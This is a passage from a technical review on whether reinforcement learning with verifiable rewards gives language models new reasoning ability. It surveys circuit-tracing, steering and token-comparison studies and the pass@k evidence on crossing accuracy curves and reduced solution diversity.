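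The proofs also don't show which training stage produced this ability. OpenAI's proof about fluid flow came from an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its strongest public model at the time. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company ran roughly 10,000 agents on the problem at a cost of millions of dollars. Better pre-training, more RLVR or the amount of computation could each explain why this system succeeded where earlier ones had not. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare versions of one model from before and after RLVR on the same problems, with the same checker and the same amount of computation.

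## What changes inside the network

Researchers can't test the selection argument's prediction about circuits from a model's written output, so they have to look inside the network. They have found circuits that carry out deductive steps in both small transformers and large language models. To learn whether RLVR produced these circuits, they also have to compare a model before and after training.

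### How researchers locate a circuit

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 1,024 attention heads. To find out which heads matter for an inference, researchers use activation patching, which takes a head's output from one run of the network and inserts it into another. Consider this prompt:

> Rule 1: if A, then C. Rule 2: if B, then D. Fact: A. Apply rule

The next token should be "1". Changing the fact to B gives a corrupted prompt of the same length, for which the next token should be "2". Before it computes probabilities, the network gives every token a score called a logit. Suppose that "1" beats "2" by 4 points on the clean prompt and loses by 4 on the corrupted one. The researchers now run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one head's output with its output from the clean run. If "1" leads by 2, this head alone has moved the result three-quarters of the way back. Nguyen, Dang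 and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, call this share the sufficiency score:

$$\text{Suff}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{corrupt}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}}-\Delta_{\text{corrupt}}}=\frac{2-(-4)}{4-(-4)}=0.75$$

Here $\Delta$ is the lead of the correct token for the clean prompt. The reverse experiment inserts the head's corrupted output into the clean run. If the lead falls only from 4 to 3, the network can still favor the correct token without this head, usually because other heads carry the same information.

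A high score shows that a head carries the choice of rule, but not that it follows a valid rule of inference. A head that found the letter A anywhere in the rules and copied that rule's number would also score well here. If Rule 1 were "if C, then A", the same head would still pick Rule 1, and the model would be affirming the consequent. So researchers also need to find out what a head responds to.

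### A deductive circuit in a small transformer

In a very small network, researchers can work out nearly the whole computation. Maltoni and Ferrara (*Deductive Logic in Language Models*, 2025) trained transformers from scratch to decide whether one implication follows from five others. A prompt might give C→D, A→B, B→C, E→F and D→E, and ask whether A→F follows. The training examples showed the chain in order (A→B, B→C, C→D, D→E, E→F) and then the verdict, 1 for yes or 0 for no. A network with two layers and one attention head per layer learned the task almost perfectly from 3,072 examples and did just as well on new ones. Memorisation can't explain the result, because the program that generated the examples can produce about 469 billion different ones.

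The head in the second layer does most of the work:

- **Rule completion.** After the network has written "A→", the head finds the given rule that begins with A and copies the letter after the arrow, B.
- **Rule chaining.** The head then finds the rule that begins with B, and the network starts its next step with B.
- **Decision.** At the end, the head checks whether F, the last letter of the question, appears at the end of any step in the written chain.

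On 4,096 new examples, more than 99% of the head's attention went to the right place during completion and chaining.

An induction head performs rule completion. Chan and colleagues used the same kind of component to explain how base models commit fallacies, but this one follows rules only in the forward direction. When it chains from B, it matches only a B at the beginning of a rule, so it moves on to B→C and not back to A→B. It can distinguish a B at the beginning of a rule from one at the end because every prompt has the same layout, so the circuit would probably fail if the layout changed.

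The parts of the circuit formed at different times. In one training run, the network was already writing every chain correctly when its verdicts on whether the proofs had succeeded were right only 55% of the time, which is close to guessing.

Training on the verdicts alone went much worse. A larger, six-layer network given up to 150,000 examples got nearly all its training problems right but did little better than chance on new ones. In an earlier version of the data, problems with the answer "no" accidentally used one more letter than the others, and a two-layer network trained on those verdicts succeeded by counting letters. On a second task, finding paths through trees of numbered points, a network trained only on yes-or-no answers also used a shortcut. It reached 80–90% accuracy by exploiting a pattern in the numbering, but its accuracy fell to 50–60% once Maltoni and Ferrara removed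 the pattern.

These failures support the worry that a network can learn to give right answers without following rules. RLVR might not fail in the same way, because these networks had to answer in a single token, while a model under RLVR writes intermediate steps that the reward can reinforce. In the chain task of Ran-Milo and colleagues, a reward for final answers did produce a deductive circuit. But Maltoni and Ferrara's circuit formed without a reward, through next-token prediction, the objective of pre-training, on text that consisted of worked deductions.

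### Deductive steps in large models

Nguyen and colleagues looked for such circuits in five language models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They gave each model a few worked deductions in a compact notation, followed by a new problem. Each step of a deduction involves choosing an established fact, deciding whether to add another, and choosing a rule to apply. The models' uncertainty was concentrated at these choices. Most of the other tokens were notation or followed directly from an earlier choice.

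For each kind of choice, the researchers built pairs of clean and corrupted prompts and ranked the heads by their sufficiency scores at the position just before the choice. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching the top 30 heads together, about 3% of the total, restored nearly all of the clean behaviour when the model chose a fact or a rule. Patching the same proportion of heads in the other models had a similar effect. For the decision to stop adding facts, patching restored roughly 60–85% of the clean behaviour. Patching a single Llama head restored about 30% when the model chose a rule. The heads that read the facts and rules from the prompt are in earlier layers, and patching the top ones restored much less, probably because many heads carry the same information.

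The researchers also set the outputs of the most important heads to zero. Disabling about 3% of all heads reduced the share of correct steps almost to nothing, while disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers did far less damage. The models kept writing in the right format, but the reasoning no longer made sense. Their scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, also fell, but by less. The heads therefore do more than deduction, and some of the damage may come from zeroing them, which is a crude method.

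The evidence that these heads follow valid rules is weaker than in the small transformer. The corrupted prompts changed facts, conditions and whole rules, but never swapped a rule's condition with its conclusion, so the patching scores can't show whether a head tracks the direction of a rule or only matches letters. The intact models were also unreliable. Qwen3-8B got about 65% of the steps right, and Llama about 50%.

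Nguyen and colleagues located a deductive circuit, but they didn't show that RLVR produced it. They did not compare models from before and after RLVR, so the heads they found could come from any stage of training.

At least some of the relevant machinery exists before RLVR. In *CircuitLens*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) disabled each of the 784 attention heads in the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B in turn and measured how much worse it became at predicting the text of olympiad-style problems and of trivial sums. They identified 46 heads that mattered particularly for the harder problems, but they don't claim to have verified a causal pathway.

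They then used these 46 heads to choose training problems for GRPO. The tenth of the problems that activated the heads least gave the best results on three of five tests, between 1.6 and 2.9 percentage points better than a random tenth. The scores varied a lot between runs, and a smaller model showed a different pattern. Still, the result counts against the simple idea that RLVR strengthens a reasoning circuit more when a training problem uses it more, since the problems that activated the heads most should then have been the best training data.

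To show that reward selected a deductive circuit, researchers would have to establish that the circuit grew stronger during RLVR, that the model's gains depend on it, and that a random reward does not have the same effect. Existing comparisons show only parts of this.

### New heads and stronger signals

When a network differs after training, the cause may be a new circuit, a stronger version of an existing one, or a change in when the model uses the circuits it already had. The last two would fit the selection argument's premise that the base model already contains weak versions of the right computations. A new circuit would mean that training can also add computations the base model lacked.

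The most direct evidence for new circuits comes from *Thinking Sparks!*, which compares the circuits that a small Qwen2.5-Math model uses on AIME 2024 problems before and after training. The original circuit contained 56 attention heads. After SFT, the circuit included 34 heads that were not in the original, and after GRPO it included 19 or 20 such heads, depending on the training problems. The heads that SFT added mostly stayed in the circuit until the end of training, whereas during GRPO heads entered and left it as the average reward rose and fell.

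A "new" head may have changed only slightly, because the circuit includes only the highest-scoring connections and a head can enter it when its score rises from just below the cut-off to just above. The original model had also already been through some post-training. Some of the difference may come from the text, since the researchers traced the original model on answers with openings such as "To determine" and the reasoning models on answers with openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem".

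Disabling the new heads gave mixed results. In a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 26.6% to 16.6%, a drop of three problems. In the 7-billion-parameter version, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. The paper also reports that amplifying the heads associated with GRPO in the original model led to gains and losses similar to those from training. If so, the heads were already useful before GRPO, which suggests that training strengthened them. The paper concludes that GRPO optimises existing pathways and doesn't build entirely new ones.

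Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity*, measured strength directly. Removing every connection in a large network one at a time would take far too long, so they estimated how much the loss $\mathcal{L}$ would change without a given connection:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx-\langle\nabla_{H}\mathcal{L},\,O\rangle$$

$O$ is the signal the connection carries, and $H$ is the internal state it feeds into. A connection is important if its signal is large and the loss is sensitive to it. The researchers compared four models of about 7 billion parameters before and after a further stage of training, using only problems that both versions of a model solved with answers of similar length.

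The average importance of connections generally rose after GRPO or PPO. With the longest stretches of text from the MATH problems, it rose by 7% in a DeepSeek model and 13% in a Mistral model. In most comparisons, importance also spread more evenly over the connections. A model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers, showed no consistent rise. But the DeepSeek and Mistral models got their rewards from trained networks, not from answer checkers. All four models had also had SFT first, so the study measures what reinforcement learning adds to imitation. Greater importance may also not mean that a model reasons more deductively.

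Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, provide better evidence for strengthening. They trained copies of the same base model on the same problems, one by SFT and one by reinforcement learning. They then used a crosscoder, a tool that breaks the internal activity of several networks down into a common set of features, or recurring patterns. For each feature, they compared the size of its contribution to the original model, $w_O$, with that to the trained model, $w_T$:

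$$\text{NRN}=\frac{\lVert w_T\rVert}{\lVert w_O\rVert+\lVert w_T\rVert}$$

A value of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally, and a value near 1 means that only the trained model uses it. Most features were close to 0.5 after either kind of training. SFT quickly introduced many specialised features, while reinforcement learning made smaller and more gradual changes.

Shi and colleagues next identified a small set of features that were more active in the reinforcement-learning model when it solved questions that the base model got wrong. Disabling these features made the trained model worse, and amplifying them in the base model improved that model, even on tasks that the researchers hadn't used to find them. Amplification can help only if the base model already has the feature in a usable form, so this result is hard to explain by new circuits alone. The result doesn't show what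 computation the features belong to, or whether that computation is valid inference. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists similar findings from earlier work, including a study in which fine-tuning strengthened a circuit that tracks objects in a text.

Any such comparison also has to allow for chance, because training the same model twice gives two different networks. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured how different. They listed the 10,000 strongest links between features in two layers of Qwen3-1.7B, then trained the model several times with each method and counted how the list changed. Their distances correspond to roughly these numbers of replaced links:

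| Training method | Between two runs of the same method | Between the base model and a trained one |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 175–194 | 294–317 |
| DPO (29 steps) | 154–170 | 161–181 |
| GRPO family | 180–201 | 172–197 |

SFT changed the list much more than chance would. After GRPO, the trained models were no further from the base model than from each other, even though accuracy on the task had improved. The researchers call this a failure to detect a change, not proof that there was none. The GRPO runs lasted only 100 to 300 steps, and the training task was calling software functions, not deduction. The researchers also found that links were just as concentrated on a few features in the base model, though other studies might credit this concentration to reinforcement learning. A 7% rise in importance measured on one trained copy of a model is therefore hard to interpret without reruns.

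### Better timing

The main evidence for better timing comes from *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, whose hybrid models closed about 76% of the gap between base models and models trained only with reinforcement learning. Venhoff, Arcuschin and their co-authors used a reasoning model's internal activity to sort the sentences in its solutions into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result, backtracking or setting a subgoal. Another language model named the kinds. For each kind, they trained a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to the base model's activity to make the model write that kind of sentence.

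To generate a solution, the hybrid runs both models on the text so far. If they agree on the most likely next token, it writes that token. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activity determines which vector to add, and the base model, steered by that vector, chooses the token. The following table shows accuracy on MATH-500, in per cent:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered |
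|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83 |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50 |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 6 |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15 |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14 |

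For the ORZ models, the hybrid steered only about 5–12% of tokens. A handful of vectors can't contain the answers to hundreds of problems, so the base model must have supplied much of the reasoning. Performance depended on both the kind of sentence the vectors steered toward and when they were applied. Choosing vectors at random cut the share of the gap recovered from about 77% to 20–28% in the two models tested. Steering at random positions made the 1.5-billion-parameter model slightly worse than no steering and recovered 28% of the gap in the 32-billion-parameter model.

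However, the hybrid still relies on the reasoning model to determine when to steer, and its steering vectors were trained on tokens that the reasoning model is more likely to produce. On MATH-500, 40–50% of the gap remained for the two larger ORZ models, which may reflect a limit of the method or something that reinforcement learning added beyond timing. The researchers interpret the low recovery for distilled models as a sign that distillation installs new mechanisms, but acknowledge that their vectors may capture those models badly. QwQ-32B resembles the distilled models, so the 76% applies to reinforcement learning that starts directly from a base model, and may not hold for the mixed training that many developers use.

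### A small number of decisive tokens

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing models' token choices. They compared three Qwen base models with four versions trained from them with reinforcement learning, two of which share a base model. In each pair, the base model wrote solutions to the MATH-500 problems, and the researchers checked which token the trained version rated most likely at each position. The two models' choices differed at only 1.0% to 4.1% of positions. In nearly all of these cases, the trained model's choice was among the base model's top five, and on average it ranked about second. It fell outside the top five at no more than 0.12% of all positions.

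The disagreements occurred mostly where the base model was uncertain. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy:

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}\pi(v\mid q,o_{<t})\log\pi(v\mid q,o_{<t})$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Entropy is 0 when the model assigns all probability to one token, and about 1.1 when it splits it evenly among three. At the positions where the models disagreed, average entropy was 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere.

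In one experiment, the base model wrote the solutions, but the researchers replaced its token with the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed. This necessarily reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, because always taking the trained model's preferred token produces the trained model's own text. In a second, more informative experiment, they used the trained model's choices only where the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2, which happened at 1.2% to 8.3% of positions. Across four pairs of base and trained models, accuracy matched the trained model's in one, came close in another, and improved substantially in the other two. The base model's uncertainty therefore largely shows where training makes a difference, but not which token to choose.

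Akgül and colleagues then tried to make the same correction without full reinforcement learning. Their method, ReasonMaxxer, samples attempts from the base model once, keeps 50 problems that the model sometimes solves, and adjusts only the tokens where the model is uncertain. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on six mathematics tests from 35.1% to 47.2%, at a cost of about $5. Two versions that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning scored 41.0% and 48.5%, at estimated costs of $600 and $6,300. ReasonMaxxer still relies on checked answers and on the same comparison of right and wrong attempts as GRPO, so the result doesn't show that the correction can be learned without a reward.

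The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning selects among abilities the model already has. The token counts are compatible with this but don't establish it. In Nguyen and colleagues' deductions, the model was uncertain at the tokens where it chose a fact or a rule, and the other tokens followed almost automatically. A model could therefore go from guessing at these choices to inferring them correctly while changing only a few per cent of its tokens. Even if the base model already ranked the right rule second, ranking it first every time could require a computation that the base model lacked.

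Some of what the steering vectors and token swaps recover may be habits that a random reward would also have brought out. The four trained models in the token comparison and all the ORZ models started from Qwen base models, and the tests were mostly standard mathematics problems. Shao and colleagues found that a related Qwen model gained 21 points on MATH-500 when trained with coin-flip rewards. Repeating both experiments on a model trained with random rewards would show how much of the change depends on the reward being correct.

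## Whether training adds ability or only makes good answers more likely

Researchers can also compare models before and after RLVR without looking inside them. They let a base model attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times and check whether it ever succeeds. Sceptics argue that if it does, RLVR only made a right answer more likely without adding any ability. How strong this argument is depends on what counts as a new ability.

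### Three meanings of a new ability

In the strictest sense, an ability is new if the base model had no chance of producing a right answer. RLVR almost never adds such an ability, and neither does any other training. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash*, a language model gives every token a probability above zero, so every finite text already has some probability. That includes correct proofs of theorems that no one has proved yet.

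In a practical sense, an ability is new if the base model's chance of success was too small for anyone to see it succeed. For ordinary purposes, a model that solves a problem once in a billion attempts can't solve it. Sampling can't measure success rates that low. After 8,192 failures in a row, researchers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 2,700.

Training adds ability in the weakest sense when it makes a model reliable at something it could already do occasionally. Most of the dispute is about whether RLVR ever does more than this.

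Pass@k is a rough tool for telling the practical sense from the weakest one. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. On a test of two such problems, its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@256 is about 92%. If training raises the success rate to 60% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises to 30% and pass@256 falls to 50%. The trained model is thirty times as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model scores higher with 256 attempts.

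### The crossing curves

This pattern is the main finding of *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, all trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. They also included two models known for high AIME scores. The six mathematics tests ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024. They also tested programming and problems with images, using starting models that had already received some post-training.

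The RLVR-trained models did better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Even the two trained models with high AIME scores eventually fell behind, although one began nearly 30 points ahead of its base model.

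Models also solved mostly the same problems before and after training. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 problems and no others. In one block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

To find out whether the trained model's solutions were also new, Yue and colleagues measured their perplexity under the base model:

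$$\text{perplexity}=\Big(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_T\Big)^{-1/T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the solution, and $p_t$ is the probability the base model assigns to token $t$ given the problem and the earlier tokens. A perplexity of 1.25 means that the geometric mean of these probabilities was 0.8. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity, like the solutions the base model is most likely to write. The paper bases its claim that RLVR adds no new reasoning paths on this result.

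This evidence is weaker than it looks because it comes from only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions each, and because perplexity averages over all the tokens in a solution. If one decisive token in a 1,000-token solution has a probability of 0.0005 under the base model instead of 0.5, the whole solution is a thousand times less likely, but its perplexity is only 0.7% higher. RLVR seems to change only a few per cent of token choices, so averaging could easily hide its effect.

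In a more controlled experiment, the researchers trained one 7-billion-parameter base model separately with six algorithms on 2,000 competition problems. On new problems of the same kind, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%. The trained models' pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and some matched or slightly exceeded the base model's 69.1%. On MATH-500, all six slightly exceeded the base model at 256 attempts. With further GRPO training, pass@256 on the new problems fell from 68.3% after 150 updates to 63.9% after 450.

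By contrast, a model distilled from R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts. But R1 was a far stronger model, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of imitation from the effect of new information.

### Lucky guesses, cut-off answers and chance

A base model that reaches a right answer once in a thousand attempts may have guessed it. A program that guesses uniformly among the 1,000 possible answers to an AIME problem has about a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A model whose answers vary more has more chances to guess correctly. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that a base model gave 9.4 different final answers on average in 16 attempts at an AIME problem, and 8.0 after RLVR.

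*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) therefore proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model answers correctly in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. In the two-problem example, Cover@0.5 rises from zero to 50% with training, while pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%. A high threshold excludes lucky guesses, but also rare successes that come from sound reasoning.

Yue and colleagues addressed the objection by reading the solutions to the hardest problems, those a model solved in under 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that a model could occasionally answer without any reasoning. The base model then had a correct chain for five of six hard problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. The curves also crossed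 in programming, where guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes a full set of tests.

These checks make pure luck an unlikely explanation for the crossing, but AIME has very few problems. On two AIME competitions, the RLVR-trained model led at every number of attempts under Wen and colleagues' CoT-Pass@K, which requires a correct chain of reasoning as well as a correct answer. The two findings are compatible if base models can write sound solutions to many hard problems but reach a large share of their rare right answers without sound reasoning.

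The limit on response length can also distort the curves, because answers that are cut off count as wrong. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, compared DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with the distilled model it was trained from. An 8,000-token limit cut off 30.6% of the starting model's answers and 12.2% of DeepScaleR's, and the curves did not cross. With a 32,000-token limit, hardly any answers were cut off and the curves did cross. The tighter limit had hidden a real loss from training, though in other cases it could make a loss appear where there is none.

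Yang also asked whether chance could explain published crossings. Scores at 100 and 101 attempts come from nearly the same answers, so error bars at each point can't establish that two curves cross. Yang built a confidence band for the whole curve of differences and required clear evidence of both an early lead and a later deficit. Of nine public models tested at ordinary token limits, one narrowly passed, and none did after correcting for the number of models tested. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine.

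That result means only that the evidence for those crossings was too weak, and they may still have happened. Yang then ran a cleaner test on 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training set, with 128 attempts per problem and a limit of 32,768 tokens. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters passed the strict test for a crossing, while two with 7 billion showed no clear loss.

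### Why the curves cross

In Yang's data, a problem's success rate before RLVR did not determine whether training made it easier or harder. Before training, the model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and the other not once. On average, hard problems became easier. Among problems that a starting model had solved only once in 128 to 256 attempts, the success rate on those that remained solvable rose by a median factor of two to seven, depending on the model.

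The later deficit came from the 2% to 3% of previously solved problems on which the success rate fell to zero. On these problems, the trained models nearly always finished their solutions normally but kept reaching the same wrong answer, often the starting model's most common mistake. Even when given up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, they still failed on most of these problems.

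Rewarding right answers can make a wrong answer to a particular problem more likely, because training on other problems changes the same network and may strengthen a method that fails on this one. If the right answer was already rare, it may then disappear from the samples before the algorithm can reinforce it.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, show why most updates can't raise pass@256. Its slope with respect to the success rate $p$ is

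$$\frac{d}{dp}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big]=k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

For $k=256$, the slope of pass@$k$ with respect to $p$ is about 198 when $p$ is 0.1% and practically zero when $p$ is 1/8. A model that solves a problem in one of eight training attempts is already almost certain to solve it within 256. Further training on that problem can barely improve its pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied and therefore make it less likely to solve other problems.

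In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over the MATH training set. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Much of the loss in pass@256 therefore came after pass@1 had almost stopped improving.

In another run, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Standard GRPO learns nothing from these, but their version gave every wrong attempt a negative reward, which makes those attempts less likely and leaves more probability for everything else. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on both of the difficult tests they used. A refined method that concentrates training on unsolved problems gave these results on AIME 2025, in per cent:

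| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 10.8 | 46.7 |
| Focus on unsolved problems | 9.9 | 63.3 |

The test has 30 problems, so the pass@256 scores correspond to 16, 14 and 19 problems solved. On three other tests, the refined method roughly matched the base model at 256 attempts and greatly improved pass@1. The usual drop in pass@256 therefore seems to result from how developers allocate training updates, rather than being an unavoidable effect of rewarding right answers.

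Chen and colleagues also followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in ordinary training, although a larger number of problems later stopped being solved. The total number solved can therefore fall even when the model has made real gains. But some of these changes would occur by chance. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all 256 attempts about 77% of the time, so the same model would also appear to solve new problems in a second batch of attempts.

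Models also produce fewer different solutions after reinforcement learning. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) sampled 256 solutions per problem from models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and grouped solutions with similar text. Reinforcement learning left far fewer groups of wrong solutions, but also fewer groups of right ones. SFT on a stronger model's solutions added groups of right solutions and largely kept the wrong ones. This fits the common practice of using SFT first, to add ways of solving problems, and then reinforcement learning, to remove the ways that fail.

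The grouping relied on shared sequences of characters, so two wordings of the same argument could count as different solutions, and some of the lost variety may have been only in the wording. In a second analysis, the researchers sorted individual sentences by meaning into kinds of steps and counted how often solutions used each kind. Reinforcement learning concentrated the solutions on a small set of frequent steps, with use falling about 2.5 times as steeply from the most common kind to the rarest. SFT spread use more evenly across the kinds.

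### The limits of reweighting

Wu and colleagues ask how far rewards could ever take a model. Their starting point is an idealised form of RLVR that changes the base model's probabilities $q$ for each question separately:

$$q_{\text{new}}(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,e^{\beta R(y)}\,q(y)$$

The reward $R(y)$ is 1 if attempt $y$ has the right answer and 0 if it does not, $\beta$ is the strength of training, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the base model is right with probability $c$, the trained model is right with probability

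$$\frac{e^{\beta}c}{1-c+e^{\beta}c}$$

With $e^{\beta}=1000$, a success rate of 1% becomes 91%, one in a billion becomes about one in a million, and zero stays zero. As in Rad and colleagues' analysis, training can't add an answer outside the base model's support, the set of outputs to which the base model gives nonzero probability.

Since that set contains every finite text, the limit rules out almost nothing in practice. It matters more in experiments that discard the least likely tokens before each draw, as most of these tests do, because a right answer that needs a discarded token will never appear, however many times the model tries. The formula doesn't predict crossing curves either. It multiplies the probability of every right answer to a question by the same factor, which is never below 1, so pass@k can't fall at any $k$. The observed losses must come from things the formula leaves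 out, such as the small number of attempts per update and the use of one network for all questions.

Because the same network handles every problem, training on some problems can also improve performance on others. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It solves the problem about once in ten billion attempts, so in practice no one will see it succeed. If training on shorter problems raises each step to 90%, the model solves the long problem 35% of the time. The solution always had some probability, so in the strict sense nothing is new, but the model has gained the practical ability to solve the problem. Wu and colleagues suggest that the gains they observed may come partly from combining unreliable skills in this way.

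### Longer training on more varied problems

Defenders of RLVR often object that the early studies used short training runs and small models, and covered little besides mathematics. The best-known attempt to go further is ProRL ("prolonged reinforcement learning"), which started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. It used a version of GRPO with several measures to keep the model's attempts varied, including periodically replacing the frozen reference copy of the model with a newer one. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) says ProRL's developers reported lasting growth in the range of problems the model could solve on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks, and plateaus on others.

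Wu and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested its models with far more attempts, up to 8,192 per problem in mathematics and 16,384 on one set of puzzles. They counted a problem as gained if only the trained model ever solved it and as lost if only the starting model did:

| Trained model | Parameters | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 1 | 1.5 billion | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
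| ProRL, version 2 | 1.5 billion | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Losses exceeded gains for every model, but both were small compared with the number of problems the models solved before and after training. The losses were smaller for the larger models, at about 5% of the problems for ProRL and under 1% for those with 14 billion parameters. This is consistent with Yang, who found no clear loss in two 7-billion-parameter models. However, the larger models had fewer attempts, and their starting models already solved nearly all the mathematics problems, which left little to gain. At least five of the six models started from distilled models, so the counts don't measure the effect of applying RLVR directly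 to base models.

ProRL's effect varied far more between the individual puzzles in ReasoningGym. The next table gives the share of puzzles solved, in per cent, by the starting model and then by ProRL:

| Puzzle | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 0 / 18 | 100 / 100 (8,192 attempts) |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 0 / 88 | 90 / 100 (4,096) |
| BoxNet (planning) | 2 / 10 | 35 / 49 (16,384) |
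| Family relationships | 14 / 84 | 100 / 88 (1,024) |
| Leg counting | 4 / 28 | 40 / 30 (1,024) |

Whether a model scores zero depends on how many attempts it gets. The starting model solved none of the dice puzzles in four attempts each, but solved all of them within 8,192 attempts each. It also often gave answers in a form the checker rejected, so Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and made the checker more tolerant. ProRL had been trained on ReasoningGym tasks and had learned the expected form, so without these changes, some learned formatting would have counted as new reasoning.

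The graph-colouring result is still impressive. The starting model solved only 37% of these puzzles within 512 attempts, whereas the model trained with ProRL solved 88% at the first attempt. For anyone who can't run hundreds of attempts and check the answers, this is in practice a new ability. On family relationships, where the answer follows from stated facts, training greatly improved ordinary accuracy, but even after 1,024 attempts the trained model failed to solve 12% of the puzzles, all of which the starting model had solved.

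Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same mathematics dataset once with SFT and once with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. At 256 attempts, SFT kept or increased the number of problems solved on all six tests, while DAPO lowered it on four and raised it on two. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0% for SFT), but SFT scored higher with 256 (66.9% against 55.2% for DAPO). Yang found the same contrast on 3,000 new problems with a smaller model. Four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096, while the SFT version stayed ahead throughout.

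### Getting similar gains without training

If RLVR only makes a base model's more probable solutions even more probable, a better way of sampling from the base model should give similar results. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this with power sampling, which aims to draw each complete solution with a probability proportional to $p^{\alpha}$, where $p$ is its probability under the base model and $\alpha$ is 4. A solution twice as probable as another under the base model then becomes 16 times as probable.

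A common shortcut, low-temperature sampling, raises the probability of each next token to a power instead. The two methods can favour different solutions. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with probability 0.4, and another leads to three solutions with probability 0.2 each. With an exponent of 4, low-temperature sampling gives the openings weights of $0.4^4$ and $0.6^4$, so it picks the first only 16% of the time. Power sampling gives them weights of $0.4^4$ and $3\times0.2^4$, so it picks the first 84% of the time. Power sampling thus favours openings that lead to one highly probable solution over those that lead to many less probable ones.

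No one can list all possible solutions, so the method approximates these probabilities by trial and error. It writes a block of text, picks a random point, rewrites everything after that point, and compares the two versions. A more probable version usually replaces the old one, and a less probable one sometimes does. After ten trials, it writes the next block. The procedure uses nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but it needs no training, checker or reference answers.

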